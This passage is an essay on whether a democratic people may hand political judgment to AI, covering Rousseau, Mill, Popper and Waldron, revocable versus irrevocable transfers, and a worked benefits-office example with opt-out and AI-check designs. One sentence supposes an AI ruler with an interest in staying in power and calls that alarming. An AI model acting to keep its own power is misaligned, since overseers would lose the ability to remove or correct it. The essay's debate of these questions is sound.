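Elsewhere in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the book that contains this chapter, Waldron says that if a people wanted to experiment with dictatorship, democratic principles might give others a reason to allow it, though this would not make the dictatorship democratic. But calling it an experiment normally implies that the people could stop it.

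Another of Waldron's arguments suggests what happens if they can't. Suppose a majority abolishes a right that some citizens regard as a condition of legitimate majority rule. Waldron thinks the vote is legitimate even by the losers' standards, because everyone still had the right when they voted. But the losers will doubt the legitimacy of every later decision, including a decision to restore the right. Similarly, the AI referendum might be run flawlessly and still give little authority to a tax law that the system passes twenty years later, when many of the people paying the tax will never have voted on the system.

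### Votes that end the freedom to vote

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can transfer its power but not its will, and that a people that simply promises to obey dissolves itself by that promise, leaving only a master and subjects. On this view, a majority that voted to transfer the people's judgment to AI would dissolve the people it acted for.

Most opponents of AI rule would not want to rely on this argument, because Rousseau used it against parliaments too. He thought the English were free only while they were electing theirs, and Kis notes that he believed any community living under laws made by representatives had given itself into servitude. Rousseau also called it absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future, a line that Holmes (1988) uses as an epigraph in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. If Rousseau is right, neither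 a vote for AI rule nor a constitutional ban on such votes can bind next year's voters.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. A vote for AI rule does the same to a people's political liberty only if it cannot be revoked.

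A majority that votes to transfer its judgment to AI also binds the people who voted against it, whereas a man who sells himself into slavery binds only himself. On the other hand, a slave loses control of his whole life, while citizens under an AI government might keep their jobs, religions and friends and lose only their part in public decisions. Mill thought even that loss was serious. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that the subjects of a despot who governed well would become passive in thought as well as in action. He did accept a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided the dictator used his power to remove obstacles to the nation's freedom.

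Karl Popper addressed the apparent contradiction in opposing a majority vote in the name of democracy. If democracy means rule by the majority, and the majority votes for a tyrant, a democrat seems bound both to accept the tyrant and to resist him. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper avoids the contradiction by defining democracy as a system in which people can dismiss their government without bloodshed. A democrat is committed to the institutions that make dismissal possible, so she can consistently oppose a vote to abolish them. By this definition, an AI government that nobody could dismiss would not be democratic, however well it ruled, but one that voters could peacefully dismiss might be, which some opponents of AI rule will find hard to accept.

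A defender of the irrevocable vote can reply that constitutions bind later voters too. Holmes asks how a founding document that pre-empts people's later consent can be compatible with the consent of the governed. According to Kis, Holmes's answer is that individuals can't act together until they have a procedure for making decisions, and can't decide anything else while that procedure is always in dispute. A constitution that is hard to amend therefore makes later choices possible. An irrevocable transfer to AI would also bind later voters, but it would take away their procedure for making choices.

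Kis also reports Waldron's objection that choosing a procedure differs from ruling out a particular decision. A constitution that banned votes for AI rule would rule out a decision, as do the clauses in some constitutions that no majority can change. But a ban on only irrevocable transfers seems closer to protecting the procedure, since later voters could still install an AI government and then remove it.

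### Why someone might want to hand over

These arguments leave out what society could lose by keeping humans in charge. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, argues that the loss could be enormous because AI systems could come to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Designers can build moral aims into a machine, whereas humans evolved without any such aim. The blogger adds that nearly every past society committed grave moral errors, and that it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

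In this view, advice from AI would not be enough, because people ignore advice they dislike, and the errors that last longest tend to be the ones they least want to correct. Bentham's Bulldog compares human control over superior AI to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. They guess that a future without deliberate moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of one based on a compromise between reasonable moral views. That compromise would in turn have less than a tenth of the value of a future guided by the correct values, if there are any.

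Bentham's Bulldog does not propose to hand over power to today's systems, and sets six conditions:

- There must be strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims.
- They must be good at moral philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to assess.
- They must be willing to revise their values and not fix them for ever.
- Their preferences must be stable and change only for good reasons, which isn't true of current models.
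- They must be intelligent enough for the decisions involved, and vastly superior to humans before they take over most decisions.
- They must first have made good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. There must then be a period in which people make the most important decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

The essay also gives several replies to the complaint that a handoff would disenfranchise people. One is that most future minds will probably be digital, and human rule may disenfranchise nearly all of them. People could hand over power simply by giving digital minds political rights, and would then be outnumbered but still have votes. This argument assumes that digital minds are conscious, which is controversial, and that nobody can manufacture voters. Replying on the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, one reader objects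 that powerful people would create large numbers of digital minds to vote for their interests. In the imaginary country, a company that could run six million such voters would outvote all the humans without a referendum.

Another reply is that participation may matter only for its results. People already elect representatives, keep children from voting and don't ask the uninformed which cancer treatments to develop. Bentham's Bulldog calls this view plausible but doesn't claim to prove it. The comparisons are weaker than they look, because children grow up and get the vote, and patients can refuse the treatment.

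The argument depends mostly on how many digital minds there could be. Bentham's Bulldog cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion for every human, and concludes that a handoff could benefit billions of them for each person who loses a say. Someone who accepts that estimate, and thinks that large enough benefits outweigh any right, should find the argument powerful. It is less relevant to a referendum about national government, because Bentham's Bulldog is willing to let humans keep the solar system while AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. Under that compromise, a country's people could still decide on its schools and taxes. Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to make serious moral errors within the solar system, but accepts this for the sake of a deal.

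In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog denies that AI rule is more likely than human rule to entrench bad institutions, but thinks an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention.

### An ideal AI ruler

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman tests the main defences of democracy by imagining an AI ruler, the "algocrat", that lacks the usual defects, which removes the practical worries. The algocrat has read everything ever digitised and can correct for the biases in that material. It has data on what citizens want but isn't bound by their wishes, and it rules according to its own assessment of justice and the common good.

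Some philosophers defend democracy by its results, saying that democracies are better at respecting human rights, settling conflicts peacefully and making people prosperous. Lechterman argues that if the algocrat did all this more reliably, such philosophers would have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation. They can point out that current AI is biased and easy to hack, but those flaws only justify waiting until AI improves.

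Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, defends this outcome-based view without discussing AI. He imagines five people roped together on a dangerous mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and the two novices demand an equal say in choosing the route. Arneson thinks the three may refuse, because nobody has a right to take part in decisions if their participation makes the decisions worse and seriously harms others. In another example, refugees are drowning off a beach, and only a few trained lifeguards can organise the rescue. The sunbathers have a duty to help, so they have a duty to obey the lifeguards.

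In both examples, everyone knows what counts as success. The climbers want to get down alive and the lifeguards want to save the swimmers, but citizens disagree about what their government should aim for. Arneson notes this difficulty when he discusses giving more power to the competent. Skill in strategy can serve bad ends as easily as good ones, and he says nobody has a clue how to construct a neutral test of moral competence. Bentham's Bulldog's requirement that AI be good at moral philosophy faces the same problem, especially since the essay stresses how much philosophers disagree. Voters in the referendum could check whether the system had run a company well, but they would have to take its moral competence largely on trust.

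Arneson also allows that rule by experts could produce better laws but leave people worse off, if having the vote makes them more public-spirited or more willing to cooperate. A philosopher who judges governments only by their results therefore has to compare more than the quality of their laws.

The outcome-based view does not give the people a right to make the transfer, either. If the algocrat would rule better, Arneson's principle favours installing it even if 60% vote against it, and if it would rule worse, a vote in its favour doesn't justify it. The referendum matters only as evidence of how well the algocrat would rule, or because people obey a government more readily when they have chosen it. Anyone who thinks the people's choice should settle the matter must value the people's power to choose for its own sake, and so has some reason to object if the people lose it.

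Other philosophers defend democracy as part of a society of equals, in which nobody has more political power than anyone else. Lechterman doubts that this rules out the algocrat, because it is not a member of society, does not live among us expecting privileges, and would be undoubtedly superior in intellect. Arneson makes a similar point about Kolodny, a leading defender of the equality view, whose ideal would allow political questions to be settled by a random process that no citizen controlled.

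This argument fails if some people can adjust the system. If a ministry can change the model's instructions, or a supplier can update it, a few citizens have influence and the rest have none. The equality view is therefore compatible with an AI ruler that nobody could change or remove, or with one that all citizens controlled equally, for example by voting on whether to keep it. Citizens could revoke only the second arrangement, but equality alone gives no reason to prefer it.

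Kis offers a reason to prefer it. He imagines a voting machine that sometimes reverses the result at random, counting every yes as a no. It treats all voters alike, yet he thinks they would be right to feel insulted, because their intentions no longer have any authority. Self-government therefore requires not only equal treatment but also that citizens together can control those who rule them. Lechterman's last defence of democracy, the value of seeing public decisions as our own, also supports this requirement, though he is unsure how much weight it has against a dramatic reduction in injustice.

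### Representatives and the power to take decisions back

Bentham's Bulldog says that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff, since people give power to politicians. Kis explains what would make this compatible with self-government. Members of parliament vote according to their own convictions, and voters can't give them binding instructions. But voters can later overrule a law in a referendum or remove the legislators at the next election.

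An irrevocable AI government offers neither form of control, so the comparison with representatives fails. The comparison is stronger for a revocable one, and Kis even gives its supporters an argument. He thinks a self-governing people has reason to commit itself to whichever procedure is more likely to reach correct decisions, as long as the people keep control. He prefers parliaments to direct votes on policy partly because one voter among millions has little reason to study an issue, whereas a representative has the time, staff and influence to make study worthwhile. An AI system might have the same advantages to a greater degree.

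Elections influence politicians even before anyone loses a seat, because most politicians want to keep their jobs. An AI system would respond to that threat only if it had an interest in staying in power, which would be alarming. Its designers would have to make it responsive in some other way, and voters would have to trust those designers. When voters remove a party, another party with its own politicians is usually ready to govern. A country that had dismissed its parliament might have no such alternative.

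A legal right to hold another referendum is therefore only part of revocability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because humans may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each of these would require something specific from the imaginary country:

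- The transfer could lapse every four years unless voters renewed it, so that ending it would not require a campaign or the system's cooperation.
- Enough people would have to remain able to draft laws, write a budget and run a ministry, much like the paid readers in the co-op.
- The electoral commission, the courts and at least part of the press would have to operate without the system, and the police and the banks would have to follow the result of the vote.

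The country could also rehearse governing without the system by switching it off for one month every two years. If humans couldn't manage alone, the transfer would already be irrevocable. Rehearsals would cost money, and the decisions made that month would probably be worse. Bentham's Bulldog might see the whole arrangement as another amateur's veto. But the power to dismiss the system is different from a veto over each decision, just as a chess team can drop Carlsen without choosing any of his moves.

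### Four possible votes

Suppose first that the proposal wins with 51% and the transfer is revocable. About 2.55 million people vote for it and 2.45 million against. The losers have to live under a government they dislike, as they would after any election, but if just over 50,000 people on the winning side change their minds, the next vote goes the other way. Miller's right to inclusion and Popper's definition of democracy both permit this if the transfer is revocable in practice. The country could reasonably require two votes a year or more apart, since Waldron accepts ways of slowing a decision that don't take it away from the voters.

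If 51% of a people of five million vote for an irrevocable transfer, 2.55 million people permanently end the political liberty of 2.45 million others. In Mill's example of a man who sells himself into slavery, the man gives up only his own liberty. Rousseau thought the majority should normally prevail, but he required unanimity for the agreement that forms a people, and it would be strange to require less for an agreement that ends one. Waldron's principle that everything is open to a vote gives the transfer the most support, but the transfer would leave nothing open to a vote afterwards.

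A near-unanimous vote is a reason to check how free the vote was, even when the transfer is revocable and so seems the easiest to accept. In 1852, about 97% of French voters officially approved making Louis-Napoléon emperor, a year after he had seized power in a coup. A 99% vote for AI rule might likewise reflect intimidation, or advice that everyone took from the same system. If support is real, holding a new vote every four years puts little burden on the supporters, because they will win it easily.

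The same point counts against making a near-unanimous transfer irrevocable. Irrevocability matters only if many people later change their minds, and then it holds them to a choice they no longer support. One reason to want it is the fear that people might panic and throw out a good government after a single bad week. Kis discusses the standard example of such self-restraint, Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. But that restraint was temporary, since the crew untied him once they had passed the island. Waldron's remedy for mass hysteria, a delay before the vote takes effect, would also deal with a panic, and it leaves people free to decide once they have calmed down.

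The 50,000 who voted against the irrevocable transfer still have a complaint, but the country might be able to meet it. In a variation on Arneson's mountain example, the novices are free to untie themselves and find their own way down at slightly greater risk. The country could similarly give its dissenters a province with its own human government, if they wanted to move and could live there without much hardship.

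A vote to transfer judgment to AI leaves out people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Rousseau said that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. Suppose an electorate of 5 million, aged 18 to 78, votes for the transfer, with 50,000 voting no. If the population stays constant, about 83,000 people join the electorate each year. Within eight months, these new voters would outnumber those who voted no, and after sixty years almost none of the people living under the system would have voted on it.

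Every generation inherits institutions it didn't choose, but today's voters, who inherited a parliament, also inherited the means to change it. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing judgment to AI to the way each generation gives up power to the next, which people accept even though they expect to disagree with their descendants. In that comparison, though, the descendants gain power, while an irrevocable transfer to AI takes it from them before they can use it.

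An advocate of the transfer can reply that later generations also have an interest in good government, which the AI system might provide and their own politicians might not. But today's voters have to guess whether the system will still govern well in sixty years. A revocable transfer lets later generations keep the system if it does and remove it if it doesn't. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, and other countries could appoint someone similar to represent those generations in a referendum on the transfer. Such a commissioner could oppose an irrevocable transfer on behalf of people not yet born, but it's hard to see what would entitle her to agree to one.

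## Members who would rather be judged by AI

A right to human judgment can protect people from having decisions about them handed to AI without their consent, but it can also force people to accept human judges when they would prefer AI.

Suppose Rosa lives in the town whose council automated its benefits office, and belongs to a minority that makes up a tenth of the residents. Every year the town receives 2,000 valid claims, 200 of them from the minority. Human officers used to wrongly refuse 30% of the minority's valid claims and 10% of everyone else's. The AI system wrongly refuses 12% of valid claims from both groups. The residents then win recognition of a collective right to human judgment, and the council brings the officers back.

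The officers wrongly refuse 240 claims a year, as many as the system did. But 60 of their wrong refusals fall on the minority, compared with 24 of the system's. So the right doesn't change the town's overall accuracy, but each year it moves 36 wrong refusals from the majority to the minority, who are a tenth of the population.

Rosa can complain that she bears the burden of a good that mostly other people enjoy. Her neighbours can like living under rules that accountable people interpret because those people treat them well. If few officers come from her minority and its members usually lose the votes, she has little say in the town's rules. An appeal doesn't help much, since another officer hears it, and she can't prove bias from her own file because any single refusal could be an honest mistake. On the collective conception, she holds the right along with everyone else, so the town sends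 her back to the officers partly in her own name.

Raz's way of adding up interests makes Rosa's position worse, because the mild interest of 18,000 residents in a shared institution could outweigh the strong interest of 2,000 in fair treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a general fear that if numbers can create rights, rights will bring back the dangers of utilitarianism that many theorists want them to prevent. Rosa can reply with Newman's service principle, which holds that a group's claims on its members must serve those members' interests. Newman allows that a person's interests as a member sometimes matter more than her interests as an individual, but it's hard to see how a small share in the town's rule-making could outweigh the rent.

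Her expectation of fairer treatment could still be mistaken. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated an algorithm on New York bail cases and found that it could jail far fewer people than the judges had, with no more crime and smaller racial disparities. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found bias against Black patients in a tool that predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. The American health system spent less on Black patients, so those with the same score as white patients were considerably sicker. A real town would have to measure its own officers and system to know whether Rosa is right.

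### Limits on outsiders and limits on members

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka distinguished external protections from internal restrictions to separate group rights that liberals should accept from those they should resist. A law that stops outsiders from buying up an Indigenous people's land is an external protection, and a rule that punishes members who give up the group's religion is an internal restriction.

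A right to human judgment can be an external protection or an internal restriction. If the town uses it against a ministry that orders councils to automate, it is an external protection, and Rosa may even support it. If it only obliges the council to keep trained officers and readable records, Rosa pays her £20 a year in tax but can still take the AI ruling. If it requires a human to decide every claim, it is an internal restriction, because it forbids her something she wants. Since mostly members give up human judgment, a right strong enough to stop them will usually be an internal restriction.

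Kymlicka objects to rules that take away members' basic civil and political liberties, but he accepts civic duties such as paying taxes and sitting on juries. A rule that denies people an AI ruling doesn't obviously do this, because nobody has a basic liberty to pick her judge, and a resident who finds officers slow can reasonably be told to wait. But equal treatment by public officials is a basic civil right, and a rule that keeps Rosa in front of officers who wrongly refuse her minority three times as often helps them violate it. The rule can therefore seriously wrong her even if it is only a modest civic burden for her neighbour.

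Kymlicka also thinks such conflicts are less common than critics fear. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley restates his argument that groups guarding themselves against outsiders mostly just want to survive, and that liberals should welcome this because it gives members meaningful choices. Halley thinks the problems with cultural rights are much deeper. Kymlicka's optimism seems harder to defend for human judgment than for culture, because the pressure on human judgment comes mainly from inside the group.

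### Whether Rosa can leave

A common answer to an unhappy member is that she may leave. Chandran Kukathas defends a strong version of this answer in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), arguing that a group may live by its own rules, even illiberal ones, as long as its members are free to leave.

Susan Moller Okin objects in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a formal freedom to leave often does little for women in traditional groups. Some groups cut short girls' schooling, marry them off early and raise them to see themselves as subordinate. The people with most reason to leave are then the least able to, and a woman who does leave may lose her family and most of what she values. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) likewise describes exit as a solution that "purports to leave the choice in the hands of each group member".

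The encyclopedia adds that members of ethnic and cultural groups can't resign as they could from a tennis club, because insiders, outsiders or both treat membership as a fact of nature. Rosa could move to a town that still uses the AI system, if she could afford to and found work there. But she would still be a member of her minority group, and officers in another town that protects human judgment may treat her no better. If the right to human judgment were national, she would have to emigrate to escape it.

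An opt-out would be much easier for Rosa than leaving town, since she could avoid the officers and stay where she is. Okin's doubts still apply. Rosa has to know that the option exists, be able to use the form, and not fear that officers will hold it against her when she next needs something from them. If her own community regards the AI system as an insult to its elders, she may also face pressure at home.

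In *Collective rights and individual autonomy* (2007), the philosopher Steven Wall gives a reason to think that her neighbours' freedom is also at stake, although he doubts elsewhere that groups have the agency needed to hold rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, an autonomous person needs a range of options, including joint options, which people can pursue only by co-ordinating with other members of their group. This need may justify giving the group a right to control its own affairs.

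Working out the town's rules together is a joint option, and no resident could have it if the council had no human officers, panels or records. This makes the argument strong against total automation, but it is much weaker against Rosa, because people may decline an option. Her refusal deprives nobody of it as long as enough others take it up. The two sides' freedoms conflict only if her leaving would close the office, and an appeal to autonomy can't settle that conflict, because both sides can make it.

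### Members against groups in court

Courts have not yet had to weigh a group's right to human judgment against a member's preference for AI. But they have decided similar disputes, in which a rule that protected a group's way of life disadvantaged some of its members.

In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the membership rule of a small tribe in New Mexico. The rule admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe, but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, had married a Navajo man in 1941, two years after the tribe adopted the rule. Her daughter Audrey grew up on the reservation but had no right to vote in tribal elections, inherit her mother's home or remain on the reservation after her mother died. The trial court upheld the rule, reasoning that the people of Santa Clara were the best judges of their own values and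 had to live with the result.

The Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was discriminatory. It held that the tribe was immune from the suit. The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 required tribes to give people the equal protection of their laws, but the Court held that the Act let federal courts step in only when a tribe had detained someone. Martinez had to take her complaint to the tribe's own institutions. Justice Byron White dissented because the Pueblo's council both made its laws and judged its disputes, and he did not believe that Congress meant to leave members' rights to "the very tribal authorities alleged to have violated them".

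Rosa would be in the same position if only the town's officers could hear complaints that they were biased. White's point suggests that whoever holds a right to human judgment should not alone decide how well the humans are judging. The majority's reasoning applies less well to Rosa's case because it relied on the tribes' status as political communities older than the Constitution, which no ordinary town can claim. Martinez also wanted her daughter admitted to the tribe, whereas Rosa wants to be exempt from human judgment.

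The tribe's members voted overwhelmingly to change the rule, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). The vote supports the view that groups can be trusted to reform themselves, but it came 34 years after the judgment.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981) went the other way. Lovelace was born a Maliseet Indian and grew up on the Tobique Reserve. When she married a non-Indian in 1970, Canada's Indian Act took away her status, and with it her right to live on the reserve, though a man who married a non-Indian kept his status. She returned after her marriage broke down, and could stay only because supporters there threatened to resist any attempt to remove her.

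Canada defended the Act as protection for the Indian minority. It said that in the nineteenth century non-Indian men had seemed a greater threat to reserve land than non-Indian women, and that Indians themselves were divided about reform. But by Canada's own figures, an average of 510 Indian women and 448 Indian men married non-Indians each year between 1965 and 1978, and only the women lost their status.

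The Committee found that Canada had breached Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right of people in minorities to enjoy their culture together. Lovelace's community existed only on that reserve. The Committee accepted that a state may limit who lives on a reserve, but said a limit needs "a reasonable and objective justification" and must be consistent with the rest of the Covenant. It found that excluding Lovelace was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. Having found this breach, the Committee didn't rule on sex discrimination, though one member, Nejib Bouziri, wrote separately that Canada had also breached the Covenant's articles on that. ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organisations, records that Canada later amended the Act.

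Necessity is a useful test for Rosa's case because a town could have an excellent reason to want human officers and still fail it. The town would have to show that its human office could not survive if she took the AI ruling. But the rule that harmed Lovelace came from the national parliament, so we can't tell from her case how the Committee would treat a rule a group made for itself. Lovelace was also asking to share in her group's common life, which Article 27 protects. Rosa could not rely on that article to avoid taking part.

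The Supreme Court of Canada's *Gosselin (Tutor of) v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2005) gives the defenders of a collective right their best precedent. Quebec admitted children to publicly funded English schools only if they had been taught in English in Canada or a parent had been taught in English there at primary level. Eight families who did not qualify argued that this violated their right to equality. Most of the parents had gone to French schools in Quebec. Until the 1970s the law let parents choose either language, but the legislature ended this, partly to protect French. The logic resembles the co-op's. An English education may help each child, but French may weaken if enough parents choose it.

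The Court unanimously dismissed the claim. Section 23 of Canada's constitutional charter gives rights to schooling in a minority language, which in Quebec is English. The parents belonged to the French-speaking majority, so they were asking the Court to use equality to extend to them a right the constitution had deliberately given to another group. The Court said that no part of the constitution ranks above another, and that real equality can require treating groups differently.

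So members can lose a choice that others have, for the sake of a shared good, without a court finding a breach of equality. But the ruling depended on a compromise written into the constitution, and few constitutions contain a comparable clause about human judgment. The families also belonged to the provincial majority and wanted an extra opportunity. They did not claim that French schools treated their children worse than other people's, whereas worse treatment would be Rosa's whole complaint.

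### Who prefers an AI decision

How many people would follow Rosa matters because a human office can survive losing some claimants but not nearly all of them. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which found that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support exceeded 75% in China and was 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain.

These figures are dated, since they predate the spread of chatbots, and they don't measure whether people would rather be judged by AI. Someone may want fewer politicians and still insist on a human judge, and "at least some" could mean anything from one seat to a whole parliament. National averages also don't show whether people whom officials have treated badly are more inclined towards AI.

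Pethig and Kroenung (2023) came closer to that point in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, which reports three studies with 1,107 participants in total. In the first, unemployed women chose whether a person or an algorithm would assess their chances of finding work, and they were more likely to choose the algorithm if the person was a man rather than a woman. The third study suggested that this was because the women expected the algorithm to be more objective than a male assessor. These findings fit Rosa's case because they show that a preference for AI can depend on which human is the alternative, but they don't show that the algorithm would have assessed the women more fairly.

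Other experiments found people reluctant to rely on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people bet on forecasts made by a person or by a statistical model. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Rosa's confidence in the system might likewise fall after its first bad ruling.

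To measure support for Rosa's position, researchers would have to describe one decision, such as a refused benefit, and ask people to choose between a named kind of human official and an AI system with stated error rates. They would then have to report the answers separately for people who say officials have treated them unfairly. But answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of how many claimants would choose the AI if it actually offered them a ruling in five minutes.

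### Ways to settle her complaint

The simplest solution is to let every claimant choose between the officers and the AI system, much as some legal systems let a defendant refuse a jury. If only the minority chose the system, minority members would benefit and nobody else would be worse off. The system would wrongly refuse 24 of their 200 claims. The officers would still decide the other 1,800 and wrongly refuse 180 of them, so total wrongful refusals would fall from 240 to 204 a year.

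But the option would also be open to people who have no complaint and just want a quick answer. Suppose the officers need to decide at least 1,000 claims a year to stay good at their work. Once more than half of the claimants leave, the officers' decisions get worse, which gives the rest a reason to leave too. Unlimited opt-out therefore fully protects Rosa but does nothing to protect the shared good, and it can leave people like her who stay with worse officers. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a failing organisation can first lose the people who care most about its quality, and with them its best critics. If the minority's most determined claimants all chose the AI system, nobody would be left to confront the officers.

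The town could solve the numerical problem by capping opt-outs at 1,000 a year, which would keep 1,000 claims for the officers, but it would then have to decide who can opt out. In a lottery with 1,600 applicants, Rosa would have a five in eight chance, and about 75 of the 200 minority claimants would go back to the officers. Charging for opt-outs, as the co-op could charge members for delegating, would be worse, because Rosa would have to pay to escape discrimination.

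Giving priority to people with a complaint like hers would meet the necessity test from *Lovelace*. With 1,000 places and 200 such claimants, the town could never truthfully say that it had to refuse one of them to save the office. But officials would have to record who belongs to which group, which some countries restrict by law and some members of minorities would resent. Priority also fails if most of the claimants are people whom the officers misjudge, because they would not all fit under the cap. In that case, though, the office would hardly be a good that the town shares.

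AI arbitration by consent suits disputes between two residents, such as Rosa's quarrel with a neighbour over a £1,000 fence. The AI system decides only if both agree. If human judges tend to favour the neighbour, he might win 65% of such cases before them but 50% before the system. Agreeing would then cost him £150 on average, so he would refuse unless the quicker procedure saved him more than that. The stronger the bias, the less likely he is to consent. Arbitration would move many small disputes from human judges to AI but leave Rosa before the judges she distrusts. In a benefits claim the other party is the council, and if it agreed in advance to every request, claimants could opt out of human judgment whenever they chose.

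The remaining possibility is to leave the decision with humans and use AI to check it. An officer decides each claim and writes down her reasons before the system gives its own ruling. If the system would have granted a claim that she refused, a second officer must review it. The officer decides first because, if she saw the system's ruling beforehand, as Nevada's referees would have, she would find it easier to agree than to disagree.

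If the system's mistakes are independent of the officers' mistakes, it will flag 88% of wrong refusals. If second officers then correct two-thirds of those, wrong refusals fall to about 12.4% for the minority and 4.1% for everyone else. The table compares this with the other arrangements for benefits claims, in rounded figures. Where there is a cap, 1,000 claimants opt out.

| Arrangement | Minority claims wrongly refused (of 200) | Other claims wrongly refused (of 1,800) | Claims that officers decide |
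|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide everything | 60 | 180 | 2,000 |
| AI decides everything | 24 | 216 | 0 |
| Opt-out that only the minority uses | 24 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Capped opt-out by lottery | 38 | 198 | 1,000 |
| Capped opt-out, minority first | 24 | 196 | 1,000 |
| Officers decide, AI checks | 25 | 74 | 2,000 |

The check does best for the town as a whole and leaves every decision with a person who can answer for it. It also does nearly as well for Rosa as the AI system would. But it depends on second officers who take the flags seriously. If they share the first officers' prejudices and correct only a third of the flagged minority claims, 42 of those claims still fail. It is also generous to assume that the model's mistakes are independent of the officers', since a model trained on their old files may have learned their bias and would then flag far fewer wrong refusals.

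Even if the check works, the officers still wrongly refuse Rosa's minority three times as often as everyone else, though both rates are lower. Whether she still has a complaint depends on what she objected to. If she objected to losing money she was entitled to, the check gives her almost everything the AI system would. If she objected to being treated as less credible than her neighbours, only the AI system treats her equally, partly by making more mistakes about them than the officers do.

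The town can combine the check with an opt-out held in reserve. An outside auditor, chosen by neither the council nor the officers, could have a sample of files decided afresh each year. If the officers' rate of wrong refusals for any group stayed above the AI system's rate for two years running, members of that group could choose the AI ruling until the gap closed. If Rosa's minority left, the office would still have 1,800 claims, enough to keep its officers skilled, and the published error rates would give them a reason to improve.

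## Peoples and Indigenous communities that decide through their own institutions

Peoples already hold a group right under international law, whereas a town that wants a right to human judgment would have to win it from a court or a parliament. The peoples' right appears in the first article of both the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, so lawyers call it common Article 1. Both treaties date from 1966, and more than 170 states have ratified each. The article lets peoples determine their political status, pursue their own economic, social and cultural development, and dispose of their natural resources. It also forbids anyone to deprive a people of its means of subsistence.

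Neither treaty defines "a people." The population of a colony clearly qualifies as one, but governments have often resisted claims by groups within their borders, partly for fear of secession. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a people normally exercises self-determination internally, by running its own affairs within an existing state.

The United Nations (2007) extended the right expressly to Indigenous peoples in its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 3 repeats the main words of common Article 1 with "Indigenous peoples" in place of "all peoples". Three other articles concern how they decide:

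- Article 4 gives them autonomy or self-government in their internal and local affairs, and in ways of paying for it.
- Article 18 lets them take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. It also lets them "maintain and develop" their own decision-making institutions.
- Article 34 protects their institutional structures, customs, procedures and, where they have them, legal systems, in accordance with international human rights standards.

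The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so it doesn't bind states as the Covenants do, but courts use it to interpret binding treaties.

### Who may bring a claim

The Optional Protocol to the first Covenant is a separate treaty that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, as Sandra Lovelace did. Complaints on behalf of a whole people have been less successful. In *A. D. v. Canada* (1984), the complainant claimed self-determination for the Mikmaq tribal society, but the Committee refused to consider the claim because he had not shown that he was authorised to speak for the society.

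Bernard Ominayak spoke for his community as the elected chief of the Lubicon Lake Band. The Lubicon are Cree who had hunted, trapped and fished across about 10,000 square kilometres of northern Alberta. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990) records his complaint that Canada had violated common Article 1 by letting the province lease the land for oil and gas exploration. The Lubicon had already tried the Canadian courts. When they asked Alberta to register a notice of their claim to the land, the legislature banned such notices and backdated the ban to nine months before the request.

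Canada objected that the Lubicon were only one of 582 Indian bands and so not a people, and that self-determination was a collective right that individuals could not invoke under the Protocol. The Committee accepted the second objection and therefore never ruled on the first. But it let members of the band complain together about their individual rights, and found that the threat to their way of life breached Article 27, the article on minority cultures that Lovelace had relied on. Canada and Alberta settled the land claim 28 years later, in 2018, for 246 square kilometres and C$113 million.

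In *The Right of Peoples to Self-Determination in Article 1*, Summers considers two ways around this obstacle. Someone might represent the people, or members might combine their individual rights into something like a people's claim. He is particularly interested in the second Covenant, which now has its own complaints procedure.

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) is more open to communities. It lists peoples' rights alongside individual ones, and organisations can complain to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights on a community's behalf. Two organisations did so for the Endorois, a herding people of about 60,000 whom Kenya had removed from the land around Lake Bogoria in the 1970s to make a game reserve. Kenya denied that the Endorois were a distinct people. The Commission held that they were, and that Kenya had violated their rights to property, religion,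 culture, natural resources and development. The African Union endorsed the decision in 2010.

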